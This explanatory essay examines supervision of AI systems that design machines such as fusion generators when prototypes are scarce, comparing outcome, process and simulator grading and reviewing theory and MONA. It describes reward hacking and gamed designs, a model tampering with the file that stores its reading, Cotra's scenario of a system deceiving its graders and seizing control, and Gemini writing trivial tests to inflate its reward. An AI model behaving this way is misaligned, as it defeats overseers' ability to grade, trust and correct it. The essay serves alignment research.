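# Supervising AI engineering work when physical trials are scarce: outcomes, process and simulators

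## Three ways to grade an AI system that designs machines

Developers can train an AI system to design machines by grading its work and adjusting the system towards whatever earned higher grades. The grade may come from a physical trial, which means building all or part of a design and measuring what it does. It may come from a simulator, a program that uses physical equations to compute how the design would behave. Or a judge, either a human expert or another AI system, may inspect and score the work. These sources differ in cost, speed and the mistakes they let through. The choice matters to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, because training on faulty grades can produce a system that exploits the faults.

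In August 2022, John Wentworth argued in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that people overseeing a powerful AI system might never catch it planning to harm them, because the harm could be a side effect of a large project such as designing a fusion power generator. A commenter called Buck suggested asking the system directly whether people would be happy with the results of its plan. Wentworth replied that nobody knows how to train a system so that its answer reflects what its own model of the world predicts.

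Another commenter, William_S, asked why training would produce a working fusion generator if it cannot produce a reliable answer to that question, when it might just as well produce something that looks to its readers like a plan for one. Ramana Kumar answered that doing something reliably in the world is easy to turn into feedback, while people's happiness with the outcome is not. Kumar's examples of feedback were human raters' opinions and a sensor reading in a "simulation or test run". On this view, training a system to score well on such feedback gives it the ability to get things done. William_S suggested that Kumar might mean letting the system build fusion generators and scoring each one by the power it produces, and agreed that this is easier than finding out whether people are happy with the outcome.

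Kumar's examples group raters, simulations and test runs together. For software, the difference between them is often small, since running the program is the test. The difference is larger for a fusion generator, because an expert can read a plan in days and a computer can simulate one, but a test run needs an actual generator. Neither commenter discussed how many generators anyone could afford to build.

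### How reinforcement learning uses a grade

The training method here is reinforcement learning, which repeats a cycle of attempts, grades and updates. The policy is the part of the system that chooses what to do next, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. When a language model works on a design, the policy takes in the brief and everything written so far and produces the next step. An attempt is one run of the policy from the brief to a finished design.

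Each attempt then receives a numerical grade, which researchers call the reward. An algorithm updates the network's parameters to make attempts like the highly graded ones more likely and attempts like the poorly graded ones less likely. The updated policy makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran a simple version of this cycle on school arithmetic. Their model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. A program kept the solutions whose final number matched the reference answer, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those. They did this for five rounds. With 7,118 training problems, one round comes to about 683,000 graded attempts, and each grade took very little compute because the program only compared two numbers.

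The cycle needs a grade for every attempt it learns from, so it suits tasks where attempts are quick and easy to check. The update depends only on the grade, so qualities that the grade leaves out don't affect what the policy learns. If the grade is a generator's power output on the first day, for example, its noise and its tendency to crack after a year will improve only by luck.

### What the grade covers and what produces it

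Outcome-based supervision means training an AI system on grades of final results, however it reached them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on the subject, writes the simplest case as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\}$$

where $x$ is the task and $y$ the final answer. The reward is 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. A generator would more naturally earn a score in kilowatts, but the principle is the same: the grade contains no information about how the system arrived at the design.

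Process-based supervision means training an AI system on judgements of its steps or proposals, made without waiting for their results, and the name covers several different arrangements. The same text defines the reward as a sum over steps, which in shortened notation is

$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $r_t$ is the score for step $t$ in the light of the task and everything before it. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay in favour of this kind of training, points out that engineers already trust some machines on such grounds. They expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and its modules were well understood. They had no record of very similar telescopes to go by.

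Model-based supervision means training an AI system on grades from a simulator or a surrogate instead of a physical trial. A surrogate is a fast statistical approximation of a simulator or of experimental data. The term is easily confused with model-based reinforcement learning, in which the system itself contains a learned model of its surroundings. For example, MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi, contains a network that maps a position and a move to the next position. Ought nonetheless classes MuZero as outcome-based because its training optimises all its parts together for reward.

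These definitions mix two questions, what the grade covers and what produces it. The table separates them, using a fusion generator as the example machine.

| What the grade covers | Physical trial | Simulator or surrogate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished design | Build the generator and measure its power | Compute the power the generator would produce | An expert reads the finished drawings and scores them |
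| The steps towards it | Build one magnet coil and measure its field before the work goes on | Compute the stress in each part as the system adds it | An expert approves or rejects each calculation and each proposed change |

William_S's proposal is in the top left cell, the usual picture of process-based supervision is in the bottom right, and model-based supervision fills the middle column. It is debatable whether a simulator's score for a finished design counts as an outcome grade. The coil in the bottom left cell is also an awkward case, because its grade is for a single step but depends on a measured result. That makes the grade an outcome signal rather than process-based supervision.

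A score given after every step can still be learned from outcomes alone. Uesato and colleagues trained a second language model, a reward model, to score partial solutions. In one version, the reward model learned from human annotators, who marked the first step with a major mistake. In another, it learned only from whether each solution ended in the right answer. Both versions scored every step, but only the first learned from people who had read the steps.

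Developers can also combine cells. Ought describes a business adviser that imitates decisions people judge to be good before seeing the results, then uses a statistical predictor of long-term results to choose among options that look equally good. In engineering, a panel could approve several designs and a surrogate model could then pick one.

*VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining outcome and process rewards, gives the usual account of the trade-off between them. Outcome rewards are hard to cheat if the checker is trustworthy, but they are sparse and don't directly show which steps helped. Process rewards give more detailed guidance, but those that come from a learned reward model inherit its biases. A trustworthy checker is easy to provide for arithmetic, but for a machine it means a well-instrumented physical trial, which is expensive.

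A correct result does not guarantee sound reasoning. Uesato and colleagues checked the steps behind their models' correct answers. The best model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone had made at least one wrong step in 12.4% of these cases, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. The models are old and the problems elementary, but the distinction also applies to engineering. A generator that passes its test because two design errors cancel may fail when someone builds it at another size.

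### Reward hacking and gamed designs

Reward hacking means earning a high grade in a way that the people who set the grade did not intend. For example, participants in a forum discussion considered specifying a fusion plant by its inputs and outputs, as a machine that takes in water and gives out helium and electricity. One participant asked why the system would produce a fusion reactor and not a battery and a leaking helium balloon.

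The battery and balloon are a gamed design, meaning one that scores well because of a fault in the simulator, test or judge rather than because it does the job. Here the fault is in the test, and a longer test would expose it because the battery would run flat. The participant also objected that a real reactor leaks some radiation. Someone who thinks of this can add a radiation limit to the specification, but that still leaves toxic chemicals, waste heat and the effect of large magnets on nearby electronics. Each addition depends on someone foreseeing the problem, so the people who wanted to delegate the design work have to do part of it themselves.

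*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, lists four mechanisms under the heading of reward hacking, and each has a plausible counterpart in machine design:

- A system can exploit a learned reward, for instance by finding a design that a surrogate overrates.
- It can exploit visible test cases, as with a generator that runs for exactly as long as the test lasts.
- It can manipulate the computing environment, perhaps by altering the file that stores the power reading.
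- It can neglect qualities that nobody measures, such as shielding.

Altering the file requires no generator at all, so reward hacking is a wider category than gamed design.

A machine can also do its job and still be a disaster. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* imagines a language model that designs a cheap generator for a home garage. The generator works as advertised, and the owner puts the plans online. The design is also easy to convert into a bomb, but the owner never asked about that. The power measurement was accurate and the system didn't game it, but even a faithful physical trial answers only the questions it was designed to answer.

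Current AI systems hack their rewards at very different rates. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, measured rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, across 25 scenarios, to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Such a wide spread among commercial models suggests that developers' choices strongly affect the rate. Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning itself contributes. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of the same model after reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. The survey calls this result suggestive, and it covers only one family of models.

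One explanation is that the grade gives the system no reason to derive an answer rather than take a shortcut. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines language models that reach correct answers on science benchmarks through shortcuts, and conjectures that training on final answers encourages this. A correct guess earns the same reward as a derivation, and more than giving up does. The paper proposes testing this hypothesis with a controlled comparison of training methods.

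### Why training on results worries alignment researchers

Customers usually discover a gamed design when they switch the machine on. Alignment researchers worry more about the AI system that learned to produce it, because that system may carry whatever dispositions its training strengthened into other work.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how reinforcement learning strengthens the computations inside a network that led to highly graded behaviour. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, training strengthens the circuits that make a robot reach for nearby rubbish. If a coding system's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a disposition to write correct code will earn a good deal of reward. A disposition to do whatever scores well will earn more, because it also passes the tests that contain errors and caters to the reward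 model's biases. Where the grade rewards something other than the intended task, training favours what the grade rewards. Reward-seeking is a learned disposition to pursue high grades as such, where that departs from the intended task.

Evaluators cannot tell from high grades which disposition produced them. A reward-seeking system will design good generators as long as that is the best way to get a high score. A schemer, which has some long-term aim of its own, will also design them well in training, because good performance gets it deployed with influence. A system with a patchwork of narrow habits could do the same. The three might look the same in training and behave quite differently afterwards. The schemer would be the most dangerous, since power is useful for almost any long-term aim.

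Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* takes this argument to its worst case. It imagines a company that trains a single system, Alex, to advance science and engineering, including energy technology, robotics and manufacturing. People grade Alex's work and make systematic errors of judgement, so in some situations Alex earns more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. Alex understands how its training works and can plan, so training pushes it to exploit those situations. Once many copies of Alex are deployed, people still grade by results but understand less and less about how Alex produces them. At that point the surest way for Alex to keep its rewards high, or to pursue nearly any other goal, is to take control of the grading and of anyone who might interfere with it. If people catch an early attempt and penalise it, Alex may learn to wait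 for a better moment.

The argument assumes, as Cotra states openly, that companies race to build the most capable systems they can, that this style of training is enough to produce such systems, and that developers take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra adopts the first and last assumptions as a starting point for analysis and does not claim that they are true. The behavioural selection account adds another reason for caution about the conclusion, because training can strengthen only behaviour that the system tries. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. Earlier training on human text also still shapes much of what they do.

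Researchers also disagree about whether deception is the main danger. In the 2022 thread, Buck argued that an AI system is much less likely to seize power if it doesn't think about deceiving its operators, because they will be watching for an attempt. Wentworth expected a sufficiently capable system to have little need to think about human resistance. He thought an engineering project could be lethal through its side effects alone, and that an overseer would have to predict those effects without help.

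The evidence is strongest for the early steps in this chain. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) notes that developers' own reports on recent leading models show reward hacking, and cites research suggesting that the habit could spread to deception and sabotage of research. A takeover of the kind Cotra describes remains an extrapolation. The argument still applies when a system is graded on measurements of real machines. A power meter is a sensor, and Ought lists compromised sensors among the ways a capable system might raise its scores.

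### The numbers in an invented example

In this invented example, a company wants to train an AI system to design small generators. Training needs 100,000 graded designs, but the budget allows only 20 prototype tests, in which engineers build a generator and measure its performance. The company also has a simulator that grades a design in minutes.

Training needs grades for 100,000 designs, and twenty tests cover only one in 5,000 of them. At five minutes a design, the simulator could grade them all in about 347 days on one computer, or three and a half days on a hundred. An engineer who spent an hour on each finished design would need about 55 working years, and longer to approve every step. Even if the company uses all twenty tests for grading, at least 99,980 grades have to come from a simulator, a surrogate or a judge.

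## Whether scarce trials push training away from outcomes

The company with 20 prototypes illustrates a general argument about how developers will train AI systems that design machines:

1. Training needs a grade for each of a large number of attempts.
2. Physical trials can grade only a few of them.
3. The remaining grades must therefore come from somewhere else.
4. The only other sources are judgements of the steps and scores from simulators or surrogates.

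If this argument is right, scarce trials push developers away from training on measured outcomes, whether or not they care about alignment. The first two premises are fairly safe for large machines, although the number of attempts needed depends on what the system has already learned. The other two are weaker, because a single physical trial can supply more than one grade and a system can learn from material that nobody graded for the purpose.

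### What twenty pass/fail tests can teach

Suppose the company records only whether each prototype works. A test with two possible results carries at most one bit of information, so twenty tests carry at most 20 bits. That would be enough to pick one design out of about a million, but only if each test split the remaining candidates in half. A test carries much less when its result is easy to predict. The average information in a test that succeeds with probability $p$ is

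$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If 1% of designs work, each test gives an average of 0.08 bits of information, or about 1.6 bits for all twenty. The chance that at least one of the twenty works is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%. The company would need to test about 300 prototypes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

The effect of twenty failures on training depends on the algorithm. A popular choice for language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with others at the same task. *Learning from Failures* (2026) gives the comparison as

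$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. When all twenty prototypes fail, every reward equals the mean, and the batch gives the update no direction.

This happens much more often to weak designers than to good ones. *I-SDPO* (2026), a paper on the same problem, calculates that all 16 attempts in a group fail 18.5% of the time if each has a 10% chance of success, but only 0.33% of the time if each has a 30% chance. In experiments with language models, *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's relative performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts failed. Weak models fail more problems anyway, so the correlation does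 not prove that the missing updates held them back.

A single success among the twenty would produce an update, but a crude one. By the formula above, the working generator would score about 4.4 and each of the others about −0.23. A prototype that stopped because of a loose cable would get the same penalty as one whose magnets could never have confined the fuel. The update would also favour every choice in the successful design, including those that did not contribute to its success.

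*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes three remedies for batches with identical rewards. One replaces such batches with new attempts, another tries to predict and skip the tasks that produce them, and a third bases the update on how uncertain the policy was at each word. New attempts take little computation on arithmetic problems, but here they require more prototypes. The third method lets training continue but adds no information about which generators work.

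*Learning from Failures* instead uses failed attempts as training material for making corrections. This is closer to what engineers do, since they can learn a good deal from a broken prototype. But a pass/fail record doesn't show what broke or whether a corrected design would work, so somebody has to diagnose the failure or test the correction.

### When a total can replace grades for each step

Some recent theory suggests that the advantage of training on step-by-step grades rather than outcomes is smaller than it looks. The usual reason for expecting an advantage is credit assignment, the problem of working out which decisions were responsible for a result.

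Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared two kinds of dataset. Both record the steps of many attempts, but one contains the true reward for every step and the other only the total for each attempt. With the second kind, a learner can search for a reward function whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals, and then treat its values as if someone had measured them. The paper proves that the resulting error is at most about

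$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of reward functions considered and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. The error is the gap between the predicted and true value of a new policy.

The remaining quantity, $C$, is the coverage or concentrability coefficient. It measures how well the recorded attempts represent the decisions the new policy would make, and lower is better. For example, a generator might have ten parts, with two options for each. In the records, engineers chose every option by tossing a coin, while the new policy always takes the better one. Each of the policy's choices appears in about half the records, so $C$ is 2. The full combination of ten choices appears in one record in 1,024, so the same ratio for complete designs is 1,024.

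Jia and colleagues showed that the smaller number is enough. If each option adds a fixed number of kilowatts regardless of the other parts, twenty exact power measurements would usually be enough to work out which option is better for every part, even if nobody had built the best combination or graded any individual part. If a fitted reward function overrates the magnets and underrates the cooling by the same amount, the errors cancel in generators that have both, but they show up in records that pair the magnets with a different cooling system.

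This relies on rewards that add up and a description of the design that leaves out most of its history. Jia and colleagues point out that the advantage disappears for a language model whose state is all the text so far. In the example, the state at the tenth part would include the nine earlier choices, and $C$ would rise from 2 to 1,024. A system that reads everything it has written before taking the next step has the same problem, unless its developers can find a shorter description that keeps whatever matters later.

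Even in the favourable case, learning from outcomes takes more attempts. Ren and Xie (2026) proved in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that having only a total for each attempt multiplies the worst-case error by an extra factor of $H$, the number of steps. Offsetting this takes $H^2$ times as many attempts (about 100 times for ten steps), ignoring constants and logarithms. Theorists consider this penalty mild because it is not exponential, but it would seem large to a company that has to build each attempt.

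### When every part has to work

A machine's performance is often not the sum of how well each part works. A fusion generator with excellent magnets and a leaking vacuum vessel may produce no power at all. Ren and Xie also studied the case where step rewards are multiplied, so that one failure reduces the total reward to zero. They proved that a learner that sees only the final results may then need on the order of $2^H$ attempts, even when coverage is good.

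For example, if only one combination works in the ten-part generator, a failed test rules out only one of 1,024 possibilities, and twenty tests of different designs have a 2% chance of including the right one. But if engineers can measure which parts worked, a single test reveals the correct option for all ten.

Learning from outcomes can still be difficult when the learner chooses its own experiments. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found an efficient method for learning from totals under a coverage condition. They also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward for each step, it grows only with the square of the number of features. Outcomes may therefore not be enough even when the design process is short.

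Long processes have a further problem, because later stages can hide the effects of earlier ones. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives polishing, rework and the mixing of production lots as examples. Suppose an engineer wants to know from final tests whether stage $t$ of an $H$-stage process went well or badly. Emadi proves that this takes at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}$$

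tests. $\Delta^2$ measures how different good and bad work look immediately after the stage, $\eta$ is the largest fraction of that difference that survives each later stage, and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. Turning the formula round gives the critical horizon, which is roughly how far back from the end a given number of tests can reach:

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

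Emadi applies this to a semiconductor process with 50 stages, $\eta = 0.85$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$. With 10,000 test wafers, the final test reaches back about 47 stages, so the process needs at least one inspection along the way. With 20 wafers, it would reach back only eight or nine. By the same simplified formula, the minimum number of wafers falls from about 17,000 with only a final test to 290 with one inspection in the middle, and to 18 with six evenly spaced inspections. A real process could need more.

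Many variants of one design provide less evidence than the same number of independent designs. If twenty prototypes share their early decisions and their results have a correlation of 0.2, they have the statistical weight of about four independent prototypes under Emadi's formula.

Emadi's result and that of Jia and colleagues seem to conflict because they rest on different assumptions. Jia and colleagues need $C$ to stay bounded, while Emadi argues that $C$ grows exponentially with the number of steps in long processes where every step can fail. Ren and Xie's later work gives another reason for the difference, since requiring every part to work can make learning from outcomes fail even when $C$ is small.

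It is hard to say how strongly signals fade in real engineering projects. Emadi tested the formula on artificial chains, where the ability to identify a bad stage fell to chance at or before the predicted distance. The chains satisfied the theory's assumptions, so the test checks the mathematics, not whether the formula describes real engineering work. Some errors leave signals that don't fade. If a cracked coil always stops the generator, its effect is still visible at the end, although the final test may not show that the coil was the cause.

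These results are a good reason to collect information close to each step, but they don't show that the information has to come from a judge. The process-supervised learner in the theory receives the true reward for each step, whereas an engineer reading a plan can only offer an opinion. Emadi's inspections can also be physical measurements of a half-finished product, which would make them outcome signals.

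### Getting more from each physical trial

The most direct objection to the scarcity argument is that engineers testing a generator would record far more than one bit of data. A prototype with 100 sensors, each taking 1,000 readings a second, would produce six million readings in a minute. Engineers could see which part failed first and under what conditions.

All these readings describe a single design. They are little help in predicting how a generator with differently shaped magnets would perform without a theory that connects the two, and a simulator is such a theory written as a program. One sensible use of the readings is therefore to correct a simulator, which can then grade thousands of designs that nobody builds. Rich data weakens the claim that almost nothing can be learned from twenty trials, but it also makes model-based supervision more attractive.

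Testing parts is a better way to keep physical outcomes in routine training. If a coil test costs one five-hundredth as much as a prototype generator, the budget for twenty generators buys 10,000 coil tests. Each test gives a measured grade for one decision, so credit assignment is easy.

Testing parts separately is less informative the more a part's behaviour depends on its surroundings. Emadi notes that engineers can test some components only after assembly. A coil that works on the bench may overheat beside other parts. Small failure rates also build up across a machine. If a generator needs all 100 of its parts and each works independently 99% of the time, the generator works only 37% of the time. Tests of parts can teach an AI system to design good parts, but it has to learn how they interact from the few complete prototypes or from a simulator.

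### Arriving at the tests already trained

The 18% chance of seeing a success applies to a system that gets 1% of its designs right. If earlier training raises this to 10%, the chance of at least one success in twenty tests rises to 88%. A system could gain that ability by training in subjects where answers are easy to grade, such as mathematics and programming, or on the written record of earlier engineering.

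Los Alamos National Laboratory has taken the second route with Prospero, a language model for fusion research. The laboratory worked with NVIDIA to train Prospero on 1.3 million documents containing scientific reports and data (Gibson, 2026, *When AI meets fusion*). NVIDIA used another language model to write 33,000 questions and drew 600 at random. The laboratory's experts cut these to 450, and scientists then studied Prospero's answers.

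None of this required a new experiment. The laboratory's next major goal is to feed experimental data into the model. Radha Bahukutumbi, the physicist in charge of the training, says the ultimate test will be to have Prospero design a new experiment, have scientists run it, and then ask Prospero to improve the result.

When physical trials are scarce, AI systems can learn from documents as well as from step grades and simulators, as Prospero shows. Documents contain the results of trials that other people have already run, and a system can imitate them without anyone grading its attempts. The evidence so far concerns answering questions, however, and it is not yet known whether Prospero can design an experiment that works.

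Outcomes that are easy to obtain in other subjects may also help train judges. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents evidence from mathematics that training a model to assess final answers can make it better at assessing individual steps. The effect varied between models. One based on DeepSeek-R1 improved at both tasks together, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at assessing answers but later got worse at finding faulty steps. It is unclear how much of this would carry over to vacuum vessels, where the judge has to know some physics as well as check the logic.

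Transfer also complicates the alignment argument. Scarce prototypes limit outcome-based supervision only in engineering, so a general system may have had years of outcome-based training on software before anyone asks it to design a generator. If that training has made it reward-seeking, grading its engineering work step by step does not undo the effect.

### Engineering tasks with easy outcomes

Some physical designs are also quick to test. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argued for process-based supervision mainly on tasks such as policy, long-range forecasting and alignment research, where outcomes take years to arrive or never do. It contrasted these with short-horizon tasks, where people can easily collect outcome data and train machines to exceed human ability. It listed "Developing physical technologies, e.g., new toxic molecules" among the short-horizon tasks, along with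 keeping people engaged with videos.

That seems right for a small molecule that a laboratory can make and test in a day, or a plastic bracket that a machine can print and load until it breaks. In both cases copies are cheap, results come quickly, and a failure in the laboratory does little harm. It suits a fusion plant much less well. Ought sorts tasks by how long their results take, and a single machine can involve both short and long tasks. A test can measure a generator's power on the first day, but predicting whether it will last twenty years is a long-range forecast.

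Automated laboratories, in which robots make and measure samples, could move more tasks into the easy group. To grade 100,000 designs in a year, a laboratory would have to finish one about every five minutes, day and night. It might manage this for small samples by preparing many at once. For generators, manufacturing and assembly would limit the rate, so robots that only speed up the measurements would make little difference.

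The scarcity argument is therefore strongest for machines that are expensive to copy, slow to show their faults and full of interacting parts.

### The price of a grade

For such machines, developers still have to choose between reviewing the AI's steps and testing its designs in a simulator. Suppose a computer costs \$1 an hour, an engineer costs \$100 an hour, and each design takes 50 steps that the engineer can review in five minutes each. With these invented figures, reviewing one design costs about \$417, which would pay for about 417 hours of computing.

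| Source of the grade | Cost per design | Cost of 100,000 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute simulation | \$0.08 | \$8,300 |
| Engineer reads the finished design for an hour | \$100 | \$10 million |
| Engineer reviews all 50 steps | \$417 | \$42 million |

On these numbers, the simulation would have to run for more than 17 days on one computer to cost as much as reviewing the steps. Some detailed simulations may be that expensive, and in those cases a surrogate could provide most of the grades.

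An AI judge would narrow the gap. Engineers could review the steps of 1,000 designs for about \$420,000, and developers could train a model to imitate the engineers' judgements. Each further grade would then require only computing time. A shortage of engineers would push developers towards AI judges for step-by-step grading, much as a shortage of prototypes pushes them towards simulators for outcome grading.

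Developers can also use a simulator to grade individual steps. After each step, they have the system complete the design several times from that point and check whether the step improved the average result. This improvement is called the advantage, and Jia and colleagues prove that training on it leads to the same best policy as training on the original rewards. With ten steps and five completions for each, grading one design takes 50 prototypes or a little over four hours of simulation, so in practice the method depends on the simulator.

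Step grades are useful only if they favour the right designs. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that a policy that maximises total step reward is certain to also get the best outcome when the step rewards always rank the best action above every inferior one. An engineer who prefers familiar magnets to better ones breaks this condition. Adding up the scores can break it too, since a design with 99 good steps and one fatal mistake gets 99 points out of 100. Emadi suggests starting with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and gradually shifting the reward towards the probability that every step is correct.

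A simulator handles the fatal mistake better if its equations cover the fault, because it computes how the parts behave together. If price were the only consideration, developers would use a simulator wherever it could compute the relevant physics in reasonable time. They would pay for judgements of steps where no program can supply the answer, such as whether the brief specifies the right machine or the safety analysis covers the right accidents.

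## What process supervision means and what it protects against

Researchers have used the term "process supervision" for at least four ways of judging the steps an AI system takes. One of them still depends on final results, so it doesn't help when physical trials are scarce. The others offer different kinds of protection.

A single step in an invented magnet design shows the differences. The magnet has a superconducting coil inside a steel case. The AI system proposes to raise the magnetic field from 10 to 12 tesla and to keep the same case. The field pushes outwards on the coil with a pressure of roughly

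$$P = \frac{B^2}{2\mu_0}$$

where $B$ is the strength of the field and $\mu_0$ is a physical constant. The system calculates that the pressure will rise from about 40 to 57 megapascals and concludes that the case is strong enough.

### Four methods that share a name

Uesato and colleagues had annotators label which steps were correct by marking the first major mistake in each solution. Lightman and colleagues took the approach further in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). An annotator checking the magnet calculation would accept 57 megapascals and reject 48, which the system would get if it forgot to square the field. The label shows whether the calculation is right, but not whether this generator needs a stronger magnet.

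Stuhlmüller and Byun, who wrote the essay from Ought, proposed breaking a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, and training a model for each on human demonstrations or feedback. For the magnet, one model might look up the strength of the steel, another might calculate the pressure, and another might compare the two. None of these models would be trained on how well the finished magnet performed. Stuhlmüller and Byun also wanted to limit how much computation happens out of sight, so that no model could build up knowledge that people cannot follow. They admitted that developers can almost always improve any one measure of performance by training all the parts together, and that the parts then soon lose their separate meanings.

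Holden Karnofsky suggested approving an AI system's proposals before anyone carries them out. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, reconstructed the scheme after exchanging comments with Karnofsky. The system thinks for a limited time, cut off from the internet and from people, and then proposes an action. Usually, a person or a simple program carries out the action, and the system starts thinking about the next one. In a small share of cases, auditors stop the work and grade the proposal without trying it. Training then changes only the thinking that the system did since its previous proposal.

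Under this scheme, the system could think about the magnet for five hours in a way nobody can follow, then propose ordering the 12-tesla coil. The auditors would grade the order, and whether the coil worked would not affect the grade. Karnofsky's scheme restricts what training can reward, but it allows the hidden thinking that Ought's method restricts.

Developers can also score a step by having the system finish the design many times from that point and counting how often it succeeds. Nobody has to understand the step, which makes the method attractive in mathematics, where a program can easily check thousands of answers.

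### Scores that depend on success

Suppose the stronger magnet raises a generator's chance of working from 10% to 20%. The company with twenty prototypes could build ten generators with it and ten without. The group with the stronger magnets would contain more working generators only about 62% of the time, and the company would have used all its prototypes to test one step. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 200 generators of each kind.

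Scoring steps by their success rate therefore uses more physical trials than grading finished designs. A simulator or surrogate could replace the prototypes, but the method would then be model-based supervision. Labels, divided tasks and approval can produce grades without a new prototype, although the graders rely on what they learned from earlier trials.

### How MONA cuts the link to later results

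Researchers at Google DeepMind developed the approval idea into a mathematically defined training method, which they called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (*MONA*; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because the system learns from the grade for its current step and ignores what happens later. The approval is non-myopic because an overseer thinks ahead when giving that grade.

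Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy $\pi$ that chooses, in each situation $s_i$, the action with the highest total reward from then on:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right] \right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the ways the rest of the attempt might go. MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with an overseer's forecast:

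$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right)$$

The immediate reward $r^I$ covers the current step. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

The effect is easiest to see when an early step influences a later grade. Suppose the AI system first writes the test procedure for the coil and then designs the coil. A lenient procedure makes a weak coil look good, as in these invented scores:

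| Test procedure | Overseer's grade for the procedure | Coil's later test score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Lenient | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training compares the totals and favours the lenient procedure. When MONA trains the step that writes the procedure, it compares only the overseer's scores, 0.9 for the thorough procedure and 0.8 for the lenient one, so it favours the thorough one. If the overseer missed the difference and gave both procedures 0.9, ordinary training would still favour the lenient procedure, but MONA would favour neither. MONA would favour the lenient procedure if it looked better to the overseer than the thorough one.

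Farquhar and colleagues put this in general terms with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. In ordinary training, arrows run from the current action through later situations to every later reward. The system is trying to maximise all of those rewards, so it has an incentive to control both the situations and the rewards. With MONA, the paths to what the system is trying to maximise end at the current step. The researchers prove that the system has an incentive to control its present situation, its immediate reward and its approval, but no later situation or reward. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

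MONA's immediate reward can come from a measurement, such as a bench test of a coil done as part of the step that designs it. MONA then combines process-based and outcome-based supervision, which suits machines whose parts are cheap to test. The coil's later effect on the finished generator would still influence the reward only through the overseer's forecast.

### Tests with programs, loans and a camera

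Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial tasks. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same rewards for each step, but ordinary training also let the reward for the second step influence training on the first.

The programming task closely resembles the coil example. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much they covered. The program's grade was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten models with each method.

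After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to write trivial tests. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. This model earned less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers had kept back. The prompt told the model to be a bad programmer, because Gemini was otherwise too good at these problems to show much improvement. The researchers believe this affected what the model explored and learned.

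In the loan task, Gemini summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only its own summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

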